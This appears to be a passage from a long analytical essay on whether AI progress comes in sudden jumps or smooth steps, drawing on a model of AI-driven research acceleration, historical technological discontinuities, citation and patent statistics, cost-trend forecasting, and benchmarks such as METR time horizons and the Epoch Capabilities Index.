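The last row reverses the order. A tenfold step adds nine times as much quality as a doubling, so tenfold steps must at first be nine times as rare to keep the average amount added per month the same. The first tenfold step therefore takes about 3.4 years to arrive on average, compared with 4.5 months for the first doubling.

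Most people who track AI progress make the first choice, because they extrapolate a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Under that choice, larger steps make an early date somewhat more likely. Going from steps that double progress to steps that multiply it tenfold raises that chance only modestly, and it makes the tail of late dates much longer.

Equal steps again give the most predictable date for a given mean. Feedback adds to this effect because the size of each step also affects how fast all later steps come. Li and colleagues give a formula for steps whose sizes follow a power law. If the median step raises quality by 74% and about one step in 18 raises it at least tenfold, the mean time to blow-up is 19 months, the same as with doublings. But the relative spread is 0.49 rather than 0.37, and the chance of blow-up within a year is about 24% rather than 14%.

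### Why the forecast does not sharpen

In this model, a forecast's uncertainty shrinks in months as the event gets closer, but stays the same relative to the time left. This is because after each step the process starts again from a higher level of quality and runs faster, but is otherwise identical. The relative uncertainty stays the same even for an observer who knows every parameter and has seen every step.

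With doubling steps, a forecaster who expects blow-up in 19 months has a typical error of seven months. When the expected time left is 1.9 months, the typical error is about three weeks. Between doublings, the expected time left stays the same because the wait is memoryless, so the forecast date moves one day later each day. The first doubling immediately cuts the expected time left from 19 months to 14.5.

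A planner in this position would do better to watch the current doubling time than the calendar. In an example from Li and colleagues, a response takes twelve months to prepare, and work on it must start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready before blow-up. The model starts at 4.5 months, so on these numbers a planner who waits for full automation would start too late.

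### How much warning the acceleration gives

Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to detect the start of an intelligence explosion. Li and colleagues asked how soon an ideal observer could do so. This observer sees every step, knows the initial rate, and knows how much each step would speed up the next if progress were accelerating. After a set number of steps, the observer must decide whether progress is accelerating or steady, with at most a 5% chance of error whichever is true.

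| Gain from each step | Steps needed | Average time taken | Speed of progress by then | Time left before blow-up (middle 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 1.7 times the initial speed | 9.4 to 10.8 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 3 times | 4.4 to 6.9 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 11 times | 0.9 to 2.8 months |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 89 times | 0.1 to 0.6 months |

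Smaller steps provide more observations for the same amount of progress. If steps are an eighth as large (on a logarithmic scale), an observer needs about four times as many, so they can decide after about half as much progress. If each step doubles software quality, it will have risen 512-fold by the time the observer can decide. Transformative AI might well arrive before then, too early for the decision to serve as a warning.

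Real observers know less than the test assumes. They see papers and product releases but often can't tell which contain a step that matters. They don't know the initial rate exactly, and Li and colleagues suspect that this uncertainty would raise the number of steps needed by about 60%. They also don't know when acceleration began, whereas the test assumes that it began with the first step. But they can use evidence that the model leaves out, such as how much of a company's research AI does without supervision. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report this to governments. If steps are large, such direct evidence is much more useful than the timing of past advances, because there are few advances to time.

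### Uncertainty about the exponents

The strength of the feedback, r, is uncertain, although the discussion so far has treated it as known. Chan and colleagues took their central values from Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research. The 90% ranges for r in those areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three ranges include values below 1, at which progress fades instead of accelerating.

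Li and colleagues fitted a probability curve to the first of these ranges. The curve gives a 26% chance that r is too low for any blow-up. If r is high enough and progress is perfectly smooth, the median time to blow-up is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten. With doubling steps and r fixed at 1.39, the chance that it takes more than five years is about 1 in 7,000.

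Uncertainty about r also makes early dates more likely. Even with no randomness in the steps, the same curve implies about a 25% chance of blow-up within the first year across all cases, including those in which it never comes. Doubling steps with a known r give 14%. So on these numbers, not knowing the strength of the feedback spreads the date more in both directions than doubling-sized steps do. Even among the cases in which blow-up is certain, the mean wait is infinite, because an r barely above 1 allows extremely long waits.

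Better data on r would narrow the range of dates, but some uncertainty would remain because no observer could predict when the next memoryless step will come, however much data they had.

Such data are scarce. Existing estimates of r come from years in which computing power was growing quickly, so they may count gains from larger computers as gains from software research. They also mostly ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make the estimates too low. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reached a similar conclusion about a separate set of economic models that two of its researchers had worked on. It is most uncertain about how much improvements in AI speed up the search for better algorithms. It calls its parameter estimates "very loose" and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

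### A delay removes the blow-up

An idea speeds up research only once someone has built it into a working system. Chan and colleagues note that training runs alone can take three months or more. Li and colleagues therefore also tried a version in which the workforce at any moment depends on software quality a fixed time earlier. However short the delay, quality never becomes infinite in finite time, whether it grows smoothly or in random steps.

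Ord explains that if every trip around the feedback loop takes at least some minimum time, the total gain over any period is finite, because only a finite number of trips fit into it and each adds a finite amount. Ord illustrates the exception with an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If computers double in speed after two years, and the faster machines then achieve the next doubling in one year, the next in six months, and so on, speed becomes infinite after four years. This happens only because the time per trip shrinks towards zero, which Ord considers highly unlikely in practice.

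Growth is still very fast with a three-month delay. Under the central exponents, the number of doublings achieved eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. The time to reach a finite threshold is a more useful comparison for forecasters. In the smooth model, software quality reaches 1,000 times its starting level after about 15 or 16 months without the delay and about 33 months with it, so the delay roughly doubles the wait.

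Moving researchers to other work also postpones the date. If companies permanently assign half the automated workforce to safety, the smooth model takes about 2.6 times as long to blow up. To prevent blow-up altogether, companies have to keep raising that share as capability grows, to 47% when software quality is ten times its starting level and 85% when it is a thousand times that level.

### What the model leaves out

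Li and colleagues assume that compute and data never hold research back, but Chan and colleagues think either might. According to the limited evidence Chan and colleagues cite, software progress alone can't cause an explosion if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments need to grow that much.

The model also assumes that luck in one step is independent of luck in the others. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It models radical and incremental innovations that arrive at random, with no AI feedback. After one component is improved, the search moves to another that can be improved further, so breakthroughs come in clusters. If AI research works this way, a cluster of advances could look like the start of an explosion, and the ideal observer's 5% error rate would be too low.

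The model's dates all count from the full automation of AI research, so its largest omission for anyone forecasting a date is the time until then. Chan and colleagues think full automation could come within a few years. If its date has a standard deviation of three years and is independent of what follows, the date of blow-up has a standard deviation of about 36 months with later steps of 1% each and about 40 months with tenfold steps. Step size after full automation therefore hardly affects how well anyone can predict the date from today, though it greatly affects how much warning people get once the acceleration has begun.

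## How lumpy past technology has been

People who disagree about how lumpy AI progress will be often look to the history of other technologies, because nobody has directly measured the steps in AI research. AI Impacts searched that history for sudden leaps. It gathered about ninety suggestions, some through a public bounty, and completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing.

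### How AI Impacts sizes a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* includes a worked example. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention now takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Five of those years have already passed, so the jump equals 95 years of progress at that rate.

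AI Impacts recorded every jump worth at least ten years of progress and classed those worth at least a century as large. A researcher then labelled each one "robust" if they judged that it clearly broke from an established trend. Many jumps were not robust. For example, Columbus's second Atlantic crossing counts as a jump of 1,465 years, but AI Impacts attributes this to factors such as chance and the crew's knowledge of where they were going.

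When a jump is measured in years of earlier progress, its size depends heavily on how slow that progress was. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year before 1987, so a jump of less than 60 kelvin equaled 140 years of progress. At the later pace of 5.7 kelvin a year, the same jump would have equaled about ten years.

The method also misses some kinds of lumpiness. If a technology stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress at once, the method counts the jump as zero years. It would therefore record no discontinuities in a technology that always advanced in such leaps, even though that progress would be extremely lumpy.

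The method also excludes the first entry in a new trend. For example, the number of scooters of a particular brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which would count as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts considers such cases common and uninteresting. It argues that an important new technology should also improve some broader measure that people were already tracking, so the jump would show up there.

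### How common the jumps were

Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump worth ten years or more of progress, and 15 had one worth a century or more. AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least ten years. These came from 63 events, because one event can move several trends. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

| Event | Measure | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 years |
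| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 years |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 years |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 years |
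| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | About 7,000 years |
| R-7 ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 years |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 years |

AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. It deliberately chose trends that looked discontinuous, so it treats this figure as a loose upper bound on the chance that an ordinary technology will jump. It may also have missed some jumps because it followed some trends for only a short time, which would make the figure too low.

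A commenter on *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* had looked at 50 technologies, chosen more or less at random, and thought the 5% base rate used in that discussion was much too low. The sample contained between four and twelve big jumps, or 8% to 24%, depending on how strictly one counts. A reply in *a prior for technological discontinuities* compared the list with AI Impacts' work and found eight items in common, three of which AI Impacts had found to have discontinuities. But some items on the list, such as robotics, cover many technologies. A jump somewhere in robotics is only weak evidence about the chance of a jump in any one kind of robot, so the rate for a single technology could be much lower.

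For forecasting dates, the yearly rate of jumps is more useful than the share of trends that had one. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) estimates that an average trend has about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump. At that rate, the chance of at least one is about 2% over 20 years and 18% over 200. A forecaster who expects AI within 20 years therefore has less reason to worry about such a jump than one who expects it in 200 years, unless AI is much more prone to jumps than the technologies in the study were.

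Grace also reports that large, robust jumps made up 1.4% of new data points but accounted for 14% of total progress, on average across the trends, so the typical jump was about ten times the size of an average advance. If a threshold is 100 average advances away and every jump is exactly that size, then by the earlier formula for unequal steps, the arrival date is as uncertain as it would be with 47 equal steps. In trends with at least one such jump, jumps accounted for 38% of progress, which is equivalent to about 30 equal steps. Both numbers would be lower if jumps varied in size, but they still suggest that progress is moderately lumpy and that the date is much easier to predict than if it depended on one breakthrough.

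### Which measures jump

Jumps were much more common in some kinds of measure than in others. AI Impacts distinguished features of a product, such as a ship's size, from measures of how well the product does its main job, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Jumps of ten years or more | Jumps of a century or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 32 |
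| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 4 |

One explanation for sudden jumps is that people put little effort into improving some features until they need them. In discussing the cost of nuclear weapons, Grace suggests that people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and usually find plenty of small ones. A feature that few people are trying to improve can improve suddenly once somebody wants it to. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles up, when the previous record was about one mile. The German army wanted to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away and accepted a small payload and poor accuracy in return. Grace thinks such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

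This points towards smooth progress in AI, since companies are trying very hard to make AI useful. But six performance trends are too few to show that progress towards well-funded goals rarely jumps. Whether a technology counts as a jump also depends on the exact task. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. For a short message, that was a jump equal to over 2,000 years of progress at the previous rate, but a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words.

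Jumps often marked the start of faster progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace did this check quickly and would want someone to repeat it before relying on it. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect the next steps to come sooner. The assumption that steps arrive independently at a constant rate would then be wrong after a jump, which is when it matters most.

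Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, describes a similar pattern, in which the first version of a major technology is usually of little practical use but then improves rapidly. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, but every six months after the laser was invented in 1960. If AI follows this pattern, people will see a poor version of a new capability before a powerful one, though they may not have long to respond. Korzekwa drew the pattern mostly from candidates for discontinuities and gave a roughly 50% chance that at least one of the post's four claims is mostly wrong.

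### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the main exception to Korzekwa's pattern, because the first one was already devastating. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half to twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. The bomb of 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, and by 1960 the figure had reached 5 million, according to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015). The size of the jump depends on how one draws the earlier trend, but AI Impacts found that it equaled more than 3,000 years of progress at the earlier rate on every version it tried.

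The jump came from new physics. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, while a nuclear bomb splits atomic nuclei, which hold vastly more energy. AI Impacts thinks this gap explains the jump better than the chain reaction does. Further work on chemical explosives would not have closed the gap, so the earlier trend could not have been used to predict when the bomb would arrive.

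Physicists had other information. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* recounts that most of them came to think nuclear weapons plausible only from about 1939. The United States then spent enormous sums and had a bomb within six years. The essay suggests that spending surged because people foresaw the jump. If a bomb obviously needs a huge project, there is little point in spending a small amount on it every year. Such a large fixed cost also means there are no useful intermediate products to show outsiders how far the work has got.

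In 1930, a forecaster predicting when the first atomic bomb would be built would have had to guess when someone would discover fission. By 1942, the date was more predictable, because the main uncertainty was how long a very large engineering project would take. The Manhattan Project's scientists still disagreed widely about how big the explosion would be, and some expected no explosion.

### The first non-stop Atlantic flight

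In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed the Atlantic in a modified bomber, averaging 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Eighty years of competition between shipping lines had produced only small gains in crossing speed. Aircraft had reached this speed without a sudden advance. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, so aircraft speed had roughly quadrupled in 16 years, or doubled every eight.

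Until 1919, no aircraft could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic nonstop. Sixteen years of progress in aircraft speed therefore entered the record of crossing speeds all at once. Grace calculates that if the Wrights' aircraft had had the range to cross in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships, too little to count as a jump.

The R-7 missile is a stricter example of the same mechanism. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. To cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic, it must travel at about 7,000 knots. The speed record for a military payload was a few hundred knots in the 1950s, so the first missile to make the crossing was bound to break it by a huge margin. Grace points out that anyone who followed the gradual improvement of rockets could have predicted this.

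In both cases, gradual work produced a sudden visible result, and the date depended on how much further the technology had to improve in the respect that held it back. Someone who tracked aircraft range in 1915 could have made a reasonable guess at the date of the crossing.

### The *Great Eastern*

Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, had about six times the volume of any other ship afloat. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compares the ship with the Royal Navy's largest warships, because no long record exists of the largest ships of all kinds. If the size of those warships grew exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of the trend in cargo capacity and 407 years ahead in weight.

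But warships had been growing faster and faster, and a hyperbola fits the record well. A hyperbola reaches infinity on a definite date, as does the curve in the model of AI that speeds up its own research. Measured against the hyperbolic trend, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead, and the eleven warships that were at least ten years ahead of the exponential trend in capacity no longer count as jumps.

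This result is only weak evidence that ship size grew smoothly, because the hyperbola nearly guarantees it. The curve for cargo capacity reaches infinity in about 1869, so it predicts ships of any size by then. A ship launched in 1858, as the *Great Eastern* was, can't be more than about 11 years ahead of the curve, however big it is. The *Great Eastern* was ahead by that maximum.

The hyperbola stopped fitting after the *Great Eastern*, as more than forty years passed before anyone launched a ship with a larger internal volume. The *Great Eastern* lost money, never filled its holds and ended up laying telegraph cables, including the second one across the Atlantic. Brunel's desire to build it and his success in finding people to pay for it may explain its size better than either curve.

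The case matters for AI because many forecasters expect AI progress to accelerate. Someone who extrapolates an accelerating curve will classify almost any advance as roughly on schedule, but someone who extrapolates a steady exponential will see many jumps in the same data. They can therefore disagree about how lumpy the record is even if they agree about every data point.

### Whether citations measure the size of an advance

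Hanson's evidence that most advances are small includes citations of scientific papers. If some fields advance in larger lumps than others, a few papers in those fields should collect an unusually large share of the citations. Hanson argues that the distribution is remarkably similar across fields, and would expect the same of machine learning.

In *Universality of citation distributions*, Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008) compared citations across 14 fields. A paper with 100 citations is about 50 times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering. But when the researchers divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, papers in all 14 fields followed nearly the same curve. The curve is lognormal, which means that the logarithms of these adjusted counts form a bell curve. On the fitted curve, the top tenth of papers receives about 44% of all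 citations.

*Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) tested the claim on 184 fields. If the curve were the same everywhere, about one paper in ten in every field would receive more than 2.36 times the average number of citations. The actual share ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in the study of paper and wood. It was below 9% or above 11% in 55 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance. The same fields also tended to have high or low shares in papers from five years earlier, so the differences were mostly not due to chance.

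Much of the disagreement comes from uncited papers, which Radicchi and colleagues left out. When Waltman and colleagues also excluded these papers, they found only 23 fields outside the range, against about 14 expected by chance. So Hanson's claim holds approximately, with exceptions including several branches of engineering. Waltman and colleagues suggest that impact may really be more concentrated in some fields than in others.

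A similar spread of citations may not mean a similar spread in the size of advances. Researchers are more likely to cite a paper that others have already cited, which could produce much the same curve in every field whatever the papers contain. Radicchi and colleagues mention that the votes candidates receive in some elections follow a similar curve, with nearly the same spread, although votes have nothing to do with technical progress. They also warn that a citation often doesn't reflect a paper's merit.

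Hanson also considered that the evidence could mislead if citations depend only on a paper's rank within its field. The year's best paper would then get about the same share of citations whether it was slightly better than the next one or a hundred times better. Hanson thought this would be surprising and wanted to see clear evidence for it. But the idea can't be tested with citations alone, because they would look the same either way. Dividing a paper's citations by its field's average also removes any information about how far a typical paper moves its field toward a goal.

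### What patents add

Hanson suggested that the value of patents might be more directly relevant. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (2000), F. M. Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff examined eight data sets on the returns from inventions and innovations, including patents. The top tenth accounted for between 48% and 93% of the total value, depending on the data set. The low end is close to the figure for citations, but the high end is far above it.

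These figures seem to contradict the claim that most of the value lies in many small innovations, but whether they do depends on how many innovations there are. Suppose that reaching a threshold takes as much progress as 1,000 average advances, and that the sizes of advances follow a lognormal distribution. If the top tenth of advances supplies 44% of the progress, as with citations, the arrival date is as uncertain as it would be with about 270 equal steps. The equivalent number of equal steps is about 220 if the share is 48%, and about 40 if it is 70%. In all three cases, a very early arrival is still unlikely. At 93%, the equivalent is only a handful of steps, because a single advance can cover much of the distance.

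Patent value is also an imperfect measure of technical progress. It reflects what the owner earned, which depends on the size of the market and the strength of the legal protection as well as on the invention. A small chemical change that turns a failed drug into a successful one may be worth billions. Patent values therefore probably exaggerate differences in how much inventions advance technology, whereas citations could hide them. Together, the two measures leave a wide range of estimates for how lumpy progress has been, and neither rules out a field in which a few advances matter enormously.

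### Small improvements in factories

Studies of individual industries come closer to measuring progress itself. Samuel Hollander's *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965) attributed most of the cost savings from technical change at DuPont's rayon plants to minor changes. John Enos's *Petroleum Progress and Profits* (1962) found that later improvements to oil refining processes saved more than the introduction of those processes had.

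This supports Hanson's view of where progress comes from and fits Korzekwa's observation that first versions are poor. But it doesn't show that dates are predictable, since the wait for the original process may still account for most of the uncertainty.

### How well cost trends predict the future

How steadily costs change is a more direct test of whether progress is predictable. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 53 technologies. They repeatedly picked a past date, forecast later costs using only the costs before it, and compared the forecast with what happened.

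The technologies improved at very different rates. The price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years, while electricity from nuclear power generally became two or three times as expensive. After inflation, the price of solar modules per watt fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Yet each technology tended to follow its own trend. Some trends broke, but Farmer and Lafond concluded that the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible.

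In their basic model, the logarithm of the cost, y, follows a random walk with a steady drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t).

Here μ is the average change per year and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Costs don't return to the old trend line after a shock, so errors build up. If a forecaster estimates μ from m years of data, the variance of the forecast τ years ahead is

K² × (τ + τ²/m).

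The first term comes from future shocks and the second from not knowing the true trend.

The same model shows how uncertain an arrival date would be. Suppose AI arrives when some cost falls to a certain level, the cost drops by about 10% a year, as solar modules' did after 1980, and a typical shock is 15%. If the forecaster knows the trend exactly, a mean wait of 200 years has a relative spread of about 0.11, close to Hanson's "10% less or 10% more". With a mean wait of 20 years, the shocks have less time to average out, so the spread is 0.34, about the same as for nine equal steps.

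A real forecaster has to estimate the trend, and with 30 years of data this raises the relative spread to roughly 0.3 for the 200-year wait and 0.4 for the 20-year wait. So even steady progress of this kind doesn't fix a distant date to within 10%. Most of the uncertainty in the 200-year forecast comes from error in the estimated speed, which averaging over future steps can't reduce.

Measuring effort instead of time does not seem to make forecasts much more accurate. Wright's law predicts costs from the total number of units made. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when a forecast based on time was too high or too low, the forecast based on production usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

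Cost records also begin only when a product exists and has a price, so they measure how steadily people improve an existing technology, not how long it took to arrive. They are therefore more relevant if improving today's AI is enough to make it transformative than if a new invention has to come first.

### Whether jumps in the parts average out

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains why a large research effort should produce smooth overall progress. The paper sets out Google DeepMind's approach to safety, which relies on general AI capabilities not making large jumps relative to inputs of computing power, data and research effort. Progress could still be very sudden in calendar time if those inputs grow suddenly.

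They argue that when a problem is heavily funded, different groups work on different parts of it, so a jump in one part has a limited effect on the whole. If the parts can substitute for each other, partly independent jumps tend to average out, as in Hanson's argument from breadth. If every part is necessary, the unsolved parts still limit overall progress after one part jumps. Researchers also tend to take the easiest gains first, which makes it harder to find a single insight that transforms even one part.

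Averaging across parts does little to smooth progress if one advance improves many parts at once. When every part is necessary, the weakest one smooths progress only while the jumps happen in the others. Suppose a job requires ten abilities, and a system does it only as well as its weakest ability allows. If nine abilities score 80 and one scores 20, improving any of the nine makes no difference, but raising the weakest to 80 quadruples overall performance in one step. The Atlantic flight was a jump of this kind, since range had been holding back speed.

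Shah and colleagues support their argument with AI Impacts' study, which found few large jumps despite an extensive search. The study also found that performance jumped less than other features did, which fits their argument. But most of the trends it covered involved nothing like the billions of dollars a year that companies spend on AI, so it is only a loose test of what happens when people invest that much.

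They make an exception for paradigm shifts. A fundamentally different approach could replace the old set of problems with a new one and progress at a different rate, which would make the old trend a poor guide. They say they would have to rethink their safety approach in that case. They think a new training technique within the current paradigm is unlikely to cause a large jump, but don't rule it out.

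Shipping lines competed to set the fastest Atlantic crossing from 1841 to 1909, and AI Impacts found no jump in that time worth more than about ten years of progress at the previous rate. This competition kept their progress in speed smooth, but it had no effect on when aircraft would overtake ships.

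## How lumpy AI progress has been

The best-known dispute over whether AI advances in jumps concerns AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in October 2017. Earlier versions of AlphaGo were trained on expert human games and used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both, trained without human games, and became superhuman after three days of playing against itself.

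In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson. Hanson expected accumulated human knowledge to be a barrier to sudden gains, but the program played better without centuries of human knowledge about Go. DeepMind had also managed with a simple design, without a market of specialised suppliers. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own practice, and that AlphaGo was nowhere near a general AI. He also admitted that he would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

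Hanson had already allowed for leaps of this kind. In *How different AGI software*, a post about an earlier round of the Go argument, he accepted that one innovation can sometimes make a big difference to a product. In a conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that Yudkowsky was overestimating the leap, and asked whether neural networks would even show up as a noticeable jump on a graph of chess programs' strength over time.

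### How much one large advance should count

In Hanson's earthquake comparison, one large advance is weak evidence that such advances are common, and two are much stronger evidence. A small calculation shows when this holds. Suppose large advances come at random, on average either once every 50 years or once every five, and someone starts out 90% sure that they are rare.

| Years of record | Chance that large advances are common, after one | After two |
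|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 82% |
| 10 | 16% | 65% |
| 20 | 3% | 23% |

With a ten-year record, one large advance raises the estimated probability that large advances are common from 10% to only 16%, while two raise it to 65%, much as Hanson said. But both advances are equally informative. Each multiplies the odds that large advances are common by ten, because they would be ten times as frequent if they were common. Ten years of observation divides those odds by six, because more large advances should have appeared in that time if they were common. This cancels most of the effect of a single advance.

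Earthquakes suit Hanson's argument because seismologists have long records of them. For AI, how much a jump should change a forecaster's estimate depends on when the record begins. Someone who counts from the 1950s should hardly change their estimate after AlphaGo Zero, but someone who thinks deep learning started a new kind of progress in about 2012 had only five years of record in 2017 and could reasonably have tripled theirs. The better test is whether further jumps followed in measures much broader than one game.

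### The length of tasks AI can complete

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced one such measure, METR's time horizon. METR times skilled professionals on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to how long the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

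The time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. It also averages over very uneven abilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

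When METR compared simple curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025, steady exponential growth fitted far better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports faster growth in recent years, with the time horizon doubling every 196.5 days over the whole record but every 130.8 days from 2023 on. Part of this speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time from 2023 on was 165.3 days, so changing the tasks raised the estimated growth for that period from about 4.6-fold a year to about sevenfold.

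In early 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* estimated that the trend through 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. That trend implied a horizon of about six hours in February, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was about 12 hours. The model was therefore roughly half a year ahead of the long-run trend, though such estimates are imprecise because METR has few very long tasks.

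When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so they could not show the size of a large jump by a later model. The trend also may not hold for ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data from inside OpenAI and Google on the tasks AI completes there, and finds horizons far shorter, and growing more slowly, than forecasts based on METR's chart imply.

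### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI can score a model without results from every benchmark, so it can compare models from different years.

Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting models that answer directly and another to the record-setting "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first line rises by about 6 points a year, and the second, which starts in September 2024, rises by about 14. All 13 reasoning models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026 are within about 2.2 points of the second line, which is eight weeks of progress at that line's rate.

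The clearest break in the series came with reasoning models. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored about 8 points above the old trend, equal to 1.3 years of progress at the old pace. This is the largest break in the index, but it falls far short of the ten years AI Impacts required to record a jump in other technologies. To qualify, o1 would have had to beat the trend by more than 60 points, about the gap between LLaMA-7B, a small model from early 2023, and GPT-5.3 Codex, a leading model from 2026. The standard is very hard to meet when progress is already fast, as the superconductor record showed.

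GPT-4 looks more like a lump. It scored 126 in March 2023, 13 points more than a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo released three months later. That gap equals about two years of progress at the pace that followed. No model beat GPT-4 until February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus scored 0.3 points higher, a difference well within the error of either score. Epoch AI's first trend line starts with GPT-4, so it excludes the jump to GPT-4.

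The scores can also be used to estimate roughly how much the size of the steps matters for dates. Models beat the overall record 17 times between GPT-4 and June 2026, and the two largest steps, o1-mini and o1, made up 35% of the total gain. Suppose a threshold is 56 points away, which is four years at the current pace, and steps of these sizes keep coming at random. By the earlier formula for unequal steps, the typical error in the date is then about a year, the same as with about 16 equal steps. The true error from this randomness may well be smaller, because errors in the scores exaggerate the steps and companies schedule their releases.

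Whether AI progress jumped in 2024 depends on which kind of curve one fits to the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds to the early part of each record and tested how well each predicted the results of later models. For the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, two separate lines did best, with a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. As with the *Great Eastern*, someone who expects acceleration could read the same data as showing no jump.

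The date of the break is also uncertain. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put it in April 2024 for the ECI, five months before the first reasoning model came out, and in October 2024 for METR's measure. A fourth index, built from a machine learning test called WeirdML, showed no break. That test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Its data also start only about a year before reasoning models came out, so a break would be hard to detect.

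Artificial Analysis, a testing company, publishes another composite index, which has gone through several versions. dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform* that some versions gave clearly implausible scores to new releases such as GPT-6 Astra. A sudden change in such an index can come from the tests as easily as from the model.

All these scales share a problem that *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) describes. One more degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has a scale on which one more point is always the same amount of extra ability. A straight line on the ECI may therefore be a curve on an equally good scale, and a small step on the first may be a large one on the second. But changing the scale doesn't affect how long a record lasted. GPT-4's lasted more than 11 months, o1's lasted three and a half, and no later record up to June 2026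 lasted longer than about two. Yudkowsky's picture of one team leaping far ahead of the rest fits early 2023 better than the years since.

### A jump or a faster pace

A one-off jump and a lasting change of pace affect arrival dates very differently. If the threshold is 56 points away and progress runs at 14 points a year, a jump of 8 points brings arrival forward by about seven months, while doubling the pace brings it forward by two years. Soon after a break in the trend, when only a few models have appeared, the two can look the same.

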